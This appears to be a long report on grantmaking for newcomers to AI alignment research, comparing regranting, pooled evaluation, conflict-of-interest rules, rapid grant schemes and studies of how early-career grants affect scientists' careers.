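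Joseph Bloom's case is a closer match for the invented funder. He had been doing independent research for six months when two regrantors gave him $25,000 in 2023 to fund six more. He released a widely used library for studying the inside of language models, and now leads work on model transparency at Britain's AI Security Institute.

Manifund chose these cases from the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting because they went well. They show that regrantors can find people early, but not how often they do. Under the plan to top up successful regrantors, early top-ups will go to those whose grants sound exciting, because it takes years to learn whether a newcomer was worth funding.

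ARPA-E, a public science agency, provides some evidence on what individuals do with this freedom. Outside experts score proposals, but a programme director can recommend one with a lower score. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that directors preferred proposals on which the experts disagreed, especially if at least one rated the proposal highly. As a result, the agency funded more uncertain and more creative ideas than it would have by following the average score.

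Panels that average scores tend to reject this kind of application, a known fault that discretion can correct. The study shows what directors chose, but it is weaker evidence on whether those choices produced better technology. The directors also had the experts' reviews, which most regrantors do not. The invented funder could copy this by showing its officer all 450 reviews and allowing a few departures from the ranking, each with a written reason.

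Nomination is a more restrictive way to use experts' knowledge. The research nonprofit FAR.AI runs a grant programme with $12 million from Coefficient Giving. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* explains that the programme can consider only researchers nominated by experts with strong track records, because FAR.AI lacks the capacity to evaluate more. All four grants it lists went to people at universities. Nomination greatly reduces the reading, but it excludes career changers whom no expert has met.

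### Evaluators shared by several funders

A funder that does not trust its own judgement can let someone else decide how to spend its money, and several funders can do this together. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-Process. The S stands for "simulation", because the software lets funders and evaluators see where the money would go under many different choices. Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, opened the method to other donors.

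*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) sets out the rules of the method, which is meant to stop donors from waiting for one another to pay first. Lightspeed Grants, an earlier programme from Habryka's organisation, called this waiting "donor-chicken".

1. Each evaluator ranks applicants by the value of the next dollar to each. That value falls as an applicant receives more, so at some point the evaluator would rather fund the next person.
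2. Each funder ranks the evaluators in the same way, and can also fund applicants directly.
3. Funders who want to back the same evaluator split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Evaluators who want the same applicant do likewise.
4. If one of them wants to give more than the other, they share the cost up to the lower amount and the keener one pays the rest.
5. Everyone sees the result and can change their rankings. Once all the funders approve, they have two months to pay.

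Suppose a large funder has $80,000 and a small one has $40,000. Both want an evaluator called Ben to control $30,000. They split this two to one, so the large funder pays $20,000 and the small one pays $10,000. The large funder gives its remaining $60,000 to Ana, and the small one gives its remaining $30,000 to Cleo.

A physicist, an engineer and a mathematician have each asked for $60,000. Ana wants to fund the physicist in full and then the engineer. Ben would give the physicist up to $30,000 and then fund the engineer. Cleo wants to fund only the mathematician. Ana controls twice as much money as Ben, so she pays $20,000 of the physicist's first $30,000 and Ben pays $10,000. Ana pays the other $30,000 alone. The money Ana and Ben have left goes to the engineer.

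| Evaluator | Physicist | Engineer | Mathematician | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $50,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Ben | $10,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Cleo | $0 | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 |

Because Ben contributes to the physicist, Ana has $10,000 left for the engineer, so neither Ben nor Ana gains much by waiting for the other. The mathematician gets money because one evaluator supports them, although a majority vote would have given them nothing. Letting a single evaluator fund an applicant protects unusual applicants better than averaging scores does.

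The example also shows a drawback for individuals, since two of the three applicants receive half of what they asked for. An organisation can hire one person instead of two, but a newcomer who needs a year's rent may not be able to use half a grant. A funder using this method for personal grants should let applicants state the smallest amount that would be useful, and reallocate the money if their award would fall below it.

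Evaluators' limited attention is a bigger problem. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an evaluator for Tallinn's fund four times, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that its last round had over 200 applications, even after those without an initial endorsement were removed. Evaluators were supposed to spend 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application. He has sometimes spent several times that, and felt the process was breaking down.

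At Lightcone Commons, a screening team reads and tags every application, but evaluators can ignore any that fall outside their interests. This is reasonable for established groups that some evaluator will recognise. But an unknown applicant may get nothing because no evaluator assessed their application, and people outside the process can't tell this from a rejection.

Lightcone Commons expected its first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, including $10 million from Tallinn if other donors matched it. By mid-November it had announced that the grants were decided, but it will take years to see how well the evaluators chose. Funders pay 2% of each grant to the evaluators and 3% to the platform. On the invented funder's $2.4 million, the evaluators would get $48,000. Three reviews for each of the 150 shortlisted applicants would cost about the same, but would guarantee that somebody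 reads each application.

### Written criteria and outside experience

In 2025 the former head of an advocacy group looked up the careers of grantmakers at five of the AI safety funders that had turned the group down. None of the grantmakers working on AI seemed to have made grants for a foundation outside the effective altruism movement. The critic also complained that these funders used no written scoring system for most AI governance grants, and that their rejections gave no scores and few reasons. This left applicants unable to tell what standard they had missed. It also kept the grantmakers, most of whom had been researchers, from checking whether that background led them to favour research.

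The critic had spent five years running public grant rounds for homelessness services. In those rounds, a programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. A panel of independent judges scored anything that couldn't be counted.

One fund manager replied that estimating cost-effectiveness had proved so difficult that grantmakers mostly had to make qualitative guesses. Another said the Long-Term Future Fund deliberately chose managers with different principles, so it had no common criteria to publish. A third worried that applicants would do things just to earn points, such as holding hundreds of useless meetings. The critic answered that funders could also score the quality of meetings, and should let grantmakers overrule the points if they explain why.

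The critic had an obvious grievance, and counting apartments is much easier than measuring progress in alignment. The NIH panels also showed that experts can disagree even with written criteria. But the evidence from hiring favours some structure, and the funder can get most of the benefit by writing down four or five criteria, with an example of a weak and a strong answer for each. The weights made almost no difference at MATS, so the funder need not spend long on them.

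Alignment funders also vary more than the criticism suggests. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received over 800 applications to the first round of its Alignment Project. It assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then judged 101 full proposals, and 60 won funding. Loïc Watine, who now directs EA Funds, worked for 16 years in other nonprofits and led teams involved in grantmaking at Innovations for Poverty Action. This kind of experience helps most with designing forms, deadlines and appeals, but not with spotting flaws in an interpretability experiment.

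### Friends, colleagues and former students

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in alignment because the people who can judge an applicant's work have often supervised them, lived with them or competed with them for money. When Hubinger made a grant to his former student, he was drawing on what he knew of the student's ability, but he was also giving money to someone he knew. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether his judgment of the student or their relationship influenced the grant more, and Hubinger might not know either.

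In the first round of Lightcone Commons, some people held several roles. Habryka ran the platform, was one of its evaluators and helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, which planned to contribute about $2 million. Parikh was also an evaluator, and led both that fund and another contributor. Lightcone waived its fees on the Long-Term Future Fund's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One reader approved but said the fees mattered less than the fact that some grants would probably go to friends and former colleagues of the people choosing.

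Worse things can happen when regrantors act alone. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) asked about the Future Fund, which used regrantors in 2022 and was financed by the founders of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Young had heard of groups of friends performing for regrantors, and of one regrantor who chose people they found attractive. These stories are second-hand, but a funder should assume that both can happen. The Future Fund kept its regrantors' names secret to discourage such behaviour. Austin Chen of Manifund, which publishes its regrantors' names, doubted that this had worked. Publishing names will attract some flattery, but it also lets other people notice an undeclared friendship.

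Personal networks also affect who gets considered. In 2019 a reader noticed that most people with independent research grants from the Long-Term Future Fund had little or no public work online. A committee member explained that another member had found some of them through networking, and that few active online writers had applied. One such writer replied that their application had lacked references because they hardly knew anyone in the field. If 13 regrantors each knew eight of the invented funder's 150 shortlisted applicants, and no two knew the same person, 46 applicants would still have no regrantor to vouch for them. An open round has to remain the main route for newcomers, while regrantors find people who would not have applied.

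Banning every conflict of interest would rule out too many good applications. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), from the blogger Scott Alexander's grant programme, mentions complicated conflicts of interest as one reason for turning down good ideas among 654 applications. Excluding only the conflicted reviewers is easier when there are enough others. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of being too close to any given applicant, a committee of five will have fewer than three independent reviewers for about 16% of applications, or 24 of the 150. With a pool of ten, this will almost never happen.

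The funder can then use different rules for different relationships.

| Tie to the applicant | What the person may do |
|---|---|
| Relative, partner, housemate, close friend or business partner | Declare it and take no part, including in discussion |
| Mentor, employer, colleague or co-author in the past three years | Answer the same questions as any referee, but neither score nor vote |
| Acquaintance, or known only through their work | Declare it and score as usual |

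Under the rule in the middle row, the funder can still use what Hubinger knew about Hoogland, but someone other than Hubinger makes the decision. Regrantors have no committee to hand the decision to, so the funder should require another regrantor to approve any grant to someone in the middle row and should forbid regrantors from funding anyone in the top row.

### When only one funder has to say yes

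Suppose a project would do harm, and each of 13 regrantors independently has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one will fund it is 1 – 0.95¹³, or 49%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. As more people are able to act alone, the decision increasingly depends on whoever overestimates the project most.

The early Long-Term Future Fund let any committee member veto a grant. A veto stops most harmful projects, but it also stops unusual ones. If each of six members independently has a 20% chance of objecting to an unusual but excellent applicant, that applicant has only a 26% chance of getting through. Lightcone Commons lets nobody block another funder's grant, because Habryka wants donors who strongly disagree to be able to share a platform.

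Requiring a second opinion is a good compromise, but it matters who picks the second person. If the regrantor can ask around until someone agrees, the harmful project still has a 14% chance of being funded, because only two of the 13 people have to be mistaken. If the funder assigns one colleague to check each proposed grant, the chance falls to about 3%. The real chances would be higher, since people who read the same forums tend to make the same mistakes.

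The same check could eliminate the best grants. An unconventional applicant whom only one regrantor in twenty would support also has a 49% chance of being funded when regrantors act alone, and a 3% chance if a colleague must agree. The second reader should therefore check only whether the work could seriously harm anyone outside the project and whether the regrantor has an undeclared tie to the applicant. Most $60,000 research grants to newcomers will pass in a few minutes, but those involving dangerous capabilities, biological data or attacks on live systems need careful scrutiny.

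Before each grant, and before learning what colleagues think, the regrantor or officer should write about a hundred words on what they expect the applicant to do, what worries them most and how they know the applicant. The funder should publish the amount, the decision-maker's name and any declared tie to the grantee, unless the grantee needs privacy. Such exceptions are common. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees asked for no public report. Someone who wasn't involved in the decision should be able to read the reasons for those grants too.

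Lightcone Commons has a useful way to check regrantors' judgement after they make grants. Donors can give chosen people, the regrantors, budgets for immediate grants. If a regrantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next full round awards to that project goes back into the regrantor's budget. Regrantors can then keep giving if others later endorse their choices. The invented funder could do something similar by having its ordinary reviewers score regrantors' picks alongside the shortlist, without telling the reviewers who picked them. It should not treat a low score as proof of a bad grant, since regrantors are there partly to back people whom a panel would miss.

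Finally, applicants and colleagues need someone to tell when they see an undeclared conflict of interest. Young and Chen both want an independent body for complaints in AI safety. Until one exists, the funder can name a person who has no vote on grants to receive complaints, give that person access to the written reasons, and promise that complaining will not affect anyone's application.

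## How much checking a small grant needs

Extra reviews, second readers and written reasons all take time, and a careful funder can always think of one more thing to check. Further checking sometimes changes a decision for the better. But it uses up reviewers' and applicants' hours and makes applicants wait, and some of them take other work in the meantime. A funder should therefore check further only while

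chance of changing the decision × gain from changing it > reviewers' time + applicants' time + cost of the delay

Ten more hours of review at $100 an hour cost $1,000. That is 1.7% of a $60,000 grant but 20% of a $5,000 one, so a procedure that suits the larger grant would be far too expensive for the smaller one. Some large funders sidestep this problem by avoiding small grants. Manifund (2025) says that Longview, which advises major donors, rarely considers anything under $200,000.

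### Ten more hours on one applicant

Suppose the invented funder's reviewers have scored an applicant comfortably high, and an officer is considering spending ten more hours interviewing the applicant and reviewing their past work. Assume there is a 10% chance that these checks reverse the decision and the money goes to someone better, a gain worth 30% of the grant. The applicant spends five hours on the extra questions, at $50 an hour. The checks also take three weeks, and there is a 5% chance that a good applicant accepts a job in that time, which would cost the funder 30% of the grant.

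| | $5,000 grant | $60,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from a better decision | $150 | $1,800 |
| Reviewers' time | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Applicant's time | $250 | $250 |
| Expected loss from the delay | $75 | $900 |
| Net result | –$1,175 | –$350 |

On these numbers, the checks are not worth doing for either grant. If the officer could do them without making the applicant wait, they would be worth $550 for the larger grant but still not worth doing for the smaller one.

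New information is much more likely to change the decision in close calls. Three new reviews for each of the 45 applicants near the funding line would cost $300 per applicant. If the reviews improve each of the 15 grants made to this group by a quarter of an average grant's output, and that output is worth what the grant costs, the gain is about $5,000 per applicant. The funder should therefore spend its extra hours on these applicants. It should also answer the 25 clear acceptances and 80 clear rejections as soon as it has identified them, since making them wait for the close calls wouldn't improve any decision.

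A rate of $100 an hour undervalues staff time at the short-staffed funders Hazell describes. An officer who has to make two $60,000 grants every working day has about four hours for each, so spending ten extra hours on one applicant could mean that two or three others get no grant. The invented funder will spend its $2.4 million with or without the extra checking, so reviewers' pay is a better measure of what the checking costs.

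*Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* also argues that grantmakers should not spend long on most grants, and that the best grants look much better than marginal ones even before they are made. If so, a quick look would find most of the best grants. But the two NeurIPS committees could hardly agree on which papers were best, so a funder of newcomers should not count on spotting the best applications quickly.

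The Survival and Flourishing Fund provides some evidence on how often a full review overturns a quick decision. It distributes fast Speculation Grants to organisations before its main review has finished. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the review endorsed $6.15 million of this money, while another $0.59 million exceeded what it recommended for the recipients. The full review would therefore have withheld about 9% of the fast money, close to the 10% in the example.

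That figure probably makes the quick decisions look better than they were. A fast grant of $50,000 counts as endorsed if the review recommends at least $50,000 for the same organisation. The evaluators may also have known which organisations already had money. The figure doesn't show how many good applicants the quick process missed. Organisations usually have a public record, so a quick check reveals more about them than about a newcomer.

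### What applications cost applicants

Funders easily overlook applicants' time because they don't pay for it. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) surveyed Australian medical researchers and found that a new proposal took an average of 38 working days. The 3,727 proposals in the 2012 round took an estimated 550 years of work, worth A$66 million in salaries. Researchers who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to win funding. The extra effort may still have helped, since people may work longest on weak proposals, but the finding gives funders little reason to demand more of it.

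If each of the invented funder's 600 applicants spent 38 days applying, their time would be worth about $9 million, nearly four times the funder's grant budget. Adding one hour to the form would take up $30,000 worth of applicants' time in total, equal to half a grant.

Application forms can be much shorter. Applying to Scott Alexander's grant programme took 15 to 30 minutes, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Apply for an ACX Grant 2025* (2025). At that rate, the 654 applicants spent a total of 160 to 330 hours, or four to eight hours for each of the 42 awards. Larger grants don't necessarily need long forms either. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for policy projects, Astralis Foundation offers grants of mostly $100,000 to $2 million and expects the first application to take under an hour.

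*Effective Altruism Grants project update* reports that the programme's short application form put projects that were hard to describe briefly at a disadvantage. The programme responded by asking for more information only when it found a project hard to assess. This follows the rule, because the extra questions go to the applicants whose answers could change the decision.

### Fast Grants

The best-known rapid grant scheme is Fast Grants, which funded research on COVID-19. Economist Tyler Cowen, bioengineer Patrick Hsu and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, started it in April 2020. RealKM (2021) reports that it launched about ten days after they had the idea. They expected a few hundred applications and received 4,000 in the first week. Over the year they raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* reports that scientists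 could ask for $10,000 to $500,000 for work that might help within six months, and could spend the money as they liked.

a16z's *What we learned doing fast grants* describes how twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, handled more than 6,000 applications. At least three reviewers read each funded application, but they didn't have to agree. The Fast Grants founders looked for projects that one or two reviewers strongly wanted to fund, so that one low score wouldn't rule out an unusual idea. The first grants went out within 48 hours and later ones within two weeks.

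The invented funder also plans three reviews for each shortlisted applicant. Fast Grants was quick mainly because its reviewers were ready to start and applications didn't have to wait for several committees. The invented funder could do the same. Its 450 one-hour reviews would take 15 people two weeks at 15 hours a week each, and would cost no more than if they were spread over three months.

For comparison, *NIH funding of COVID-19 research in 2020* (2021) found that NIH took an average of 151 days from announcing a funding opportunity to making an award. That includes the time applicants spent writing, so comparing it with 48 hours exaggerates the difference, but NIH was still far slower.

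In a survey of Fast Grants recipients, reported in Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and 32% said it had sped up their work by "a few months". One grant supported SalivaDirect, a successful COVID-19 test from Yale. Its developers could not get timely money from their own school of public health, despite the university's $30 billion endowment.

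These answers are weak evidence of the scheme's effect. They come from 81 recipients, who had reason to be grateful and perhaps to hope for more money. A scientist also can't be sure what another funder would have done a month later. The founders published no comparison with the thousands of applicants they turned down, some of whom presumably did the work anyway. Funders can ask rejected applicants too, though few may be available. GiveWell's (2025) survey of organisations it had dealt with included four that it had declined to fund after a late-stage investigation, and two of them replied.

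The quality of the research is also uncertain. RealKM counts more than 356 papers that credit Fast Grants, but a paper can credit a small grant that made no difference to it. InfluenceWatch reports that several research scientists, including infectious disease specialists, doubted that such hasty review could produce well-constructed studies.

Conditions in 2020 were unusual as well. A few months mattered enormously because thousands of people were dying every day, and Cowen himself claimed in Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* that science funding can be better and faster "in times of emergency". Many people think alignment is also urgent. If newcomers have only two useful years before AI does most of the research, a month of waiting uses up 4% of that time, which is a good reason to decide faster but hardly a reason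 to decide in two days.

A more serious difference is that Fast Grants accepted only principal investigators, the scientists who lead research groups, who were already working on COVID-19. Universities had hired them and could check their ethics approvals and manage their money. Fast Grants relied on years of checking by others, which most newcomers to alignment haven't been through.

### Officers who could skip peer review

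The US National Science Foundation tried something similar in ordinary times. From 1990, its Small Grants for Exploratory Research let programme officers fund risky or urgent ideas without outside reviewers. Wagner and Alexander evaluated the scheme in 2013, using citations, interviews and a survey, and concluded that it had produced some transformative research. They also found that officers spent far less on it than the 5% of their budgets the rules allowed.

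This evidence is more relevant to the invented funder than evidence from the pandemic, because the officers had no emergency to justify quick decisions. However, the successful grants don't show that peer reviewers would have rejected the same ideas. The unspent money suggests that officers need more than permission to move fast. If a grant made without reviewers fails, the officer has nobody to share the blame with, and so may prefer the slower process even when it adds nothing.

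### Rapid grants in alignment

BlueDot Impact made its first 77 rapid grants for a total of just over $50,000, or about $650 each. Most paid for computing or access to AI models, for running evaluations, training small models or repeating published safety research. BlueDot looks for work already in progress, a specific cost that is holding it up and a reason to think the work matters. It has since raised the maximum grant to $10,000. It aims to decide in about five working days and may call applicants who want more than $5,000.

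BlueDot concluded that the programme worked, and said that some of its most valuable grants were not for computing. But it was judging its own grants after only a few months. Most of the money went to people who had taken or helped teach its courses. As with Fast Grants, the staff could decide quickly partly because someone had already watched many of the applicants work. A funder without its own courses could get the same advantage by offering rapid grants to recent participants in programmes it trusts and asking those programmes' staff about them.

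Individuals can move even faster. According to Manifund, Leo Gao launched a programme of small grants on the day he circulated a document about it. He wanted unusual, ambitious ideas that others might hesitate to fund, and soon made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical AI safety. With $100,000 at stake in total, a few failed grants would lose little money, so it makes sense to look for a reason to say yes.

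ACX Grants makes larger awards and takes longer. In 2025 its grants ranged from $5,000 to $150,000. It closed applications in mid-August and had announced most of the winners by the end of October. It gave $15,000 for training AI models to report honestly on how they make decisions, and also funded genetically engineered corn and an HIV clinic in Kenya. This range of subjects makes applications hard to judge. *ACX Grants Results 2025* says the programme turned down some good ideas because it could not evaluate them deeply enough to feel comfortable. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*, which covers an earlier round with 656 applications, gave a similar reason for rejections, the lack of a qualified evaluator. A funder with little time for checking may therefore reject projects because it doesn't understand them.

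Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* follows up on earlier rounds, but the updates are incomplete and rely largely on what grantees report. Success can also be hard to define. One grant supported a campaign for a new voting method in Seattle. The proposal failed, but a different reform that its opponents had put forward as a distraction unexpectedly passed. Alexander could not say whether the grant had succeeded.

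The newest experiment is a $1 million round on grantmaking.ai, a public database of AI safety projects. Brooks (2026) announced it on 29 June in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, with a priority deadline of 13 July and decisions due by 28 July. Individuals could ask for $5,000 to $50,000, including for a career change if their earlier work justified it. The organisers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away, so the remaining $900,000 would pay for 18 to 180 grants of that size. Brooks's announcement and Manifund's (2026) page for the round both describe plans made before the awards, so they don't show what the round funded or whether decisions were made on time.

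One avoidable weakness of the design is that reviewers could see one another's private scores. A commenter warned that people would be swayed by early comments and famous names, and Brooks replied that the team had considered hiding the scores but decided against it for this round. Hiding them until everyone has finished would take no extra time.

Another reply under the announcement said there seemed to be more money than great applicants. If a funder has money left over, rejecting a mediocre applicant doesn't help a better one, and the gain from further checking is mostly the money saved. Checks for fraud and harm are then as useful as before, but careful ranking is much less useful.

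| Scheme | Size of grant | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | up to $10,000 | about five working days (target) |
| grantmaking.ai | $5,000–$50,000 | 15 days after the priority deadline (target) |
| ACX Grants 2025 | $5,000–$150,000 | up to 11 weeks after the deadline |
| Fast Grants | $10,000–$500,000 | 48 hours at first, later two weeks |
| Astralis Foundation | mostly $100,000–$2 million | up to eight weeks (target) |

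Fast Grants made the second-largest grants in the table but decided on them faster than most of the other funders decided on much smaller ones. A funder should spend more hours on a larger grant, but the applicant need not wait longer for a decision.

### Checks to keep at any speed

Even a two-day scheme should keep the checks that are quick and prevent serious mistakes. The times below are rough guesses for an officer who has done the job before.

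| Check | What to do before paying | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Match the legal name, the bank account and the person on a short call | 15 |
| Reference | Contact someone who has worked with the applicant, using details from an employer's or university's website | 20 |
| Legal limits | Confirm that the funder may pay this person for this work, and that their visa allows it | 20 |
| Possible harm | Have someone who understands the risks read the plan | 10 |
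| Conflicts of interest | Ask everyone involved in the decision to declare any ties | 5 |

Together the checks take 70 minutes and cost about $117, which is 0.2% of a $60,000 grant, 2.3% of a $5,000 grant, and 18% of BlueDot's average grant of $650. A funder making grants as small as BlueDot's can save some of this by paying the computing company directly instead of sending money to an individual.

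A US private foundation generally needs the tax authority's advance approval of its procedure for funding individuals' study or research. A funder that can't manage the approval process can pay through a host. In the grantmaking.ai round, applicants didn't need a legal entity because Manifund distributed the money. Manifund's *Grant Agreement* restricts each grant to the purposes the applicant has described. One unsigned agreement on its site identifies the recipient by a username and the project by a single word, so it would be very hard to enforce. The funder should insist on a legal name and two or three sentences about the work.

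A check for harm should include the harm a project could do if it succeeds. Reviewers in the first ACX round worried that terrorists, dictators or people building more capable AI might use some applicants' work. If ten minutes of reading raises such a worry, the officer should set aside the time limit and consult an expert. The possible loss is then far larger than the grant, so the rule justifies many more hours of checking.

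Conflicts of interest need not slow a decision much either. In 2025 one ACX grant of $50,000 went to a company run by Alexander's friend, who had also evaluated applications for the programme for years. An outside funder shared the cost, which is a sensible way to handle the conflict only if that funder judges the project independently rather than trusting Alexander.

### Signs of too much haste or delay

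When a grant is rushed, the first mistakes are often administrative. In *I did my first ever grant last month*, kiankyars (2026) describes giving away about $5,700 in credits for AI models. The application form did not collect email addresses at first, so kiankyars could not follow up with the first 33 of the 85 applicants. The form also left out whether unsuccessful applicants would hear back. A friend testing the form would probably have noticed both mistakes within ten minutes.

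Signs of haste that appear later are more serious. The funder may learn after paying that another funder had already covered the same costs, or that the referee barely knew the applicant. A month later, reviewers may be unable to explain why they supported someone. Many rejections may be marked "could not evaluate", in which case the funder should have a suitable expert review some of them before the next round. Paying in stages limits the money lost on a hasty acceptance, but it doesn't help applicants who were hastily rejected.

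Delay is harder to see, because applicants who give up rarely explain why. The obvious signs are successful applicants who have taken another job by the time the offer arrives, and a stream of emails asking for news. *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) disclosed that the fund had put about 40% of the grants above its bar on hold because it was unsure how much money it would have. One commenter had just spoken to an applicant who knew nothing about the holds. Another commenter had applied at the end of April and had received neither a rejection nor any word of a hold.

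Payment can also be slow after a quick decision. One applicant to Lightspeed Grants got an answer within a week but was still waiting for the money two months later. Someone who needs the grant to pay rent can't start work until the money arrives, so the funder should measure the time from application to first payment.

Applicants may care more about a reliable date than an early one. *Uncommon career advice*, by a former applicant, urges grantmakers to set a hard deadline and to worry more about lateness than about total time. The writer would now withdraw any application still unanswered after a date they had chosen themselves. The invented funder could promise answers within eight weeks and plan to finish in six. If it is going to miss the date, it should say so beforehand and give a new one. It should also offer an earlier decision to anyone who can show a competing job offer.

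Funders probably lean towards delay because a bad grant embarrasses them in public but losing an applicant doesn't. To counteract this, the officer can record when each application arrived, when the funder decided and paid, and which checks changed the decision. If reference calls changed no decisions on the 40 grants in the first round, they could still matter for up to about 7% of grants, and they are worth keeping because each takes only 20 minutes. If ten-hour investigations changed no decisions, the funder should stop doing them for applicants who already have high scores.

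## Size, length and renewal of support

The invented funder has chosen its 40 grantees but has not decided whether $60,000 for a year is the right offer. It could fund more people for less time, promise a few people several years, or start everyone on a short grant and renew the grants of those who do best. The choice depends partly on how an early grant affects a career, which several large studies of young scientists have tried to measure.

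### Just above and just below the line

Economists estimate the effect of a grant by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line, a method called regression discontinuity. If a funder ranks 150 applicants and funds 40, the people ranked 40th and 41st are nearly alike, but only one has a grant. Over many rounds, any later gap between people in those two positions is mostly due to the money. Comparing all winners with all losers is misleading, because reviewers picked the winners for their promise.

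Funders do not always follow their own rankings, and the method can allow for this. Suppose 80% of applicants just above the line and 20% of those just below it get a grant, and ten years later the first group is 6 percentage points more likely to be doing research. Being above the line raised the chance of getting a grant by only 60 percentage points, so the estimated effect of a grant is 6/0.6, or 10 percentage points. This estimate applies only to borderline applicants, and a grant may do much more or much less for someone at the top of the list.

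In *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (2011), Jacob and Lefgren applied the method to everyone who sought an NIH postdoctoral fellowship between 1980 and 2000. A fellowship led to about one additional paper over the next five years, a 20% increase. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), they found that NIH's main research grant also added about one paper, but this was only a 7% increase because these scientists already published more. They suggest that researchers who lose an NIH grant often find money elsewhere.

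Fellowships also affect whether people go on to lead their own research. According to *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, an NIH fellowship raised the chance of later winning the agency's main research grant by 4.6 to 6.1 percentage points, or one extra grant-holder for every 16 to 22 fellowships. At that rate, the invented funder's 40 grants would produce about two extra grant-holders.

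The largest effects come from the Netherlands, where one programme is the main source of money for young scientists. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) followed recent doctoral graduates who had applied for the programme's €250,000 early-career grants. Over the next eight years, applicants just above the funding cutoff won about €180,000 more in later grants than those just below it, not counting the first grant. They were also more likely to become full professors (28% against 19%). Sociologists call this pattern of early success leading to later success the Matthew effect.

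The grant did not lead winners to publish more papers or receive more citations, but they were more likely to win the next grant up, partly because more of them applied. Of the narrow winners, 59% applied for it and 26% won it, compared with 40% and 10% of the narrow losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate of one in four, about 15% would have won. Applying less often explains roughly 5 of the 16 points between the groups. The rest could come from reviewers' respect for past winners, or from winners writing better proposals because the grant gave them time.

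A funder should not count all of these gains as benefits to science. Universities have a limited number of professorships, so a grant that helps one person get one may keep out someone equally good.

### Does rejection make people stronger?

In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won NIH's main research grant between 1990 and 2005 with 623 who narrowly missed it. A near miss raised the chance of permanently leaving the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points over ten years. The near-miss scientists who stayed published about as many papers per person as the winners, but in the first five years 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

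The grant was worth an average of $1.3 million over five years, but the near-miss group received only $290,000 less per person from NIH than the winners in that time, and the gap then closed. The study therefore mostly compares people who got a large grant immediately with people who got one a little later or not at all.

The near-miss group might have done better because rejection drove out its weaker scientists. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the winners who had published the most papers with the fewest hits, until the same share of each group remained. The near-miss group was still ahead, so the researchers concluded that the setback itself had probably improved people's work.

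This correction can fail. Suppose 60 of 100 winners apply again, for reasons unrelated to their ability, but only the best 40 of 100 losers do. Dropping the weakest 20 of the 60 winners leaves the best two-thirds of a typical group of winners, while the losers who reapplied are the best two-fifths of all losers. Those losers will therefore look stronger, even though they learned nothing from being rejected.

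*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* repeats both analyses with data from six funders in Europe and North America, and its results favour this explanation. Among borderline applicants who applied again about five years later, those who had first been rejected had more citations than those who had been funded. But the difference disappears when the comparison includes people who never reapplied, and one of the paper's reviewers noticed that a single funder, in Austria, seems to account for the whole effect. NIH was not among the six funders, so the original finding may still hold there.

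The replication also found a Matthew effect, but a much smaller one than in the Dutch study. Among borderline applicants, 20% of winners and 18% of losers later won a bigger grant. In the replication, this gap arose mainly because winners applied more often, whereas more frequent applications explained only about a third of the Dutch gap.

Results from other countries are mixed. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, found that grant winners later raised more research income but otherwise did no better overall. Women who won grants, however, gained more citations and influence than women who did not win. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found no effect on papers, citations or completed doctorates among young Russian medical researchers.

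These results are compatible if an early grant mainly keeps people in the field and only sometimes improves their work. The effect on publications was larger for postdocs than for scientists who already ran laboratories, probably because postdocs had fewer other sources of money. Newcomers to alignment may depend on grants even more, since a software engineer who is rejected can stay in software. But nearly everyone in these studies had a doctorate, and several of the grants were far larger than $60,000, so the explanation is more likely to apply to alignment than the specific numbers are.

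### Long awards and tolerance of failure

If grants work mainly by letting people continue their research, longer grants should help more. The best-known evidence on length comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US nonprofit that funds biologists for five years at a time and usually renews their funding at least once. Its scientists can change direction freely. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically last three to five years, pay for a specific project and are hard to renew after a failure.

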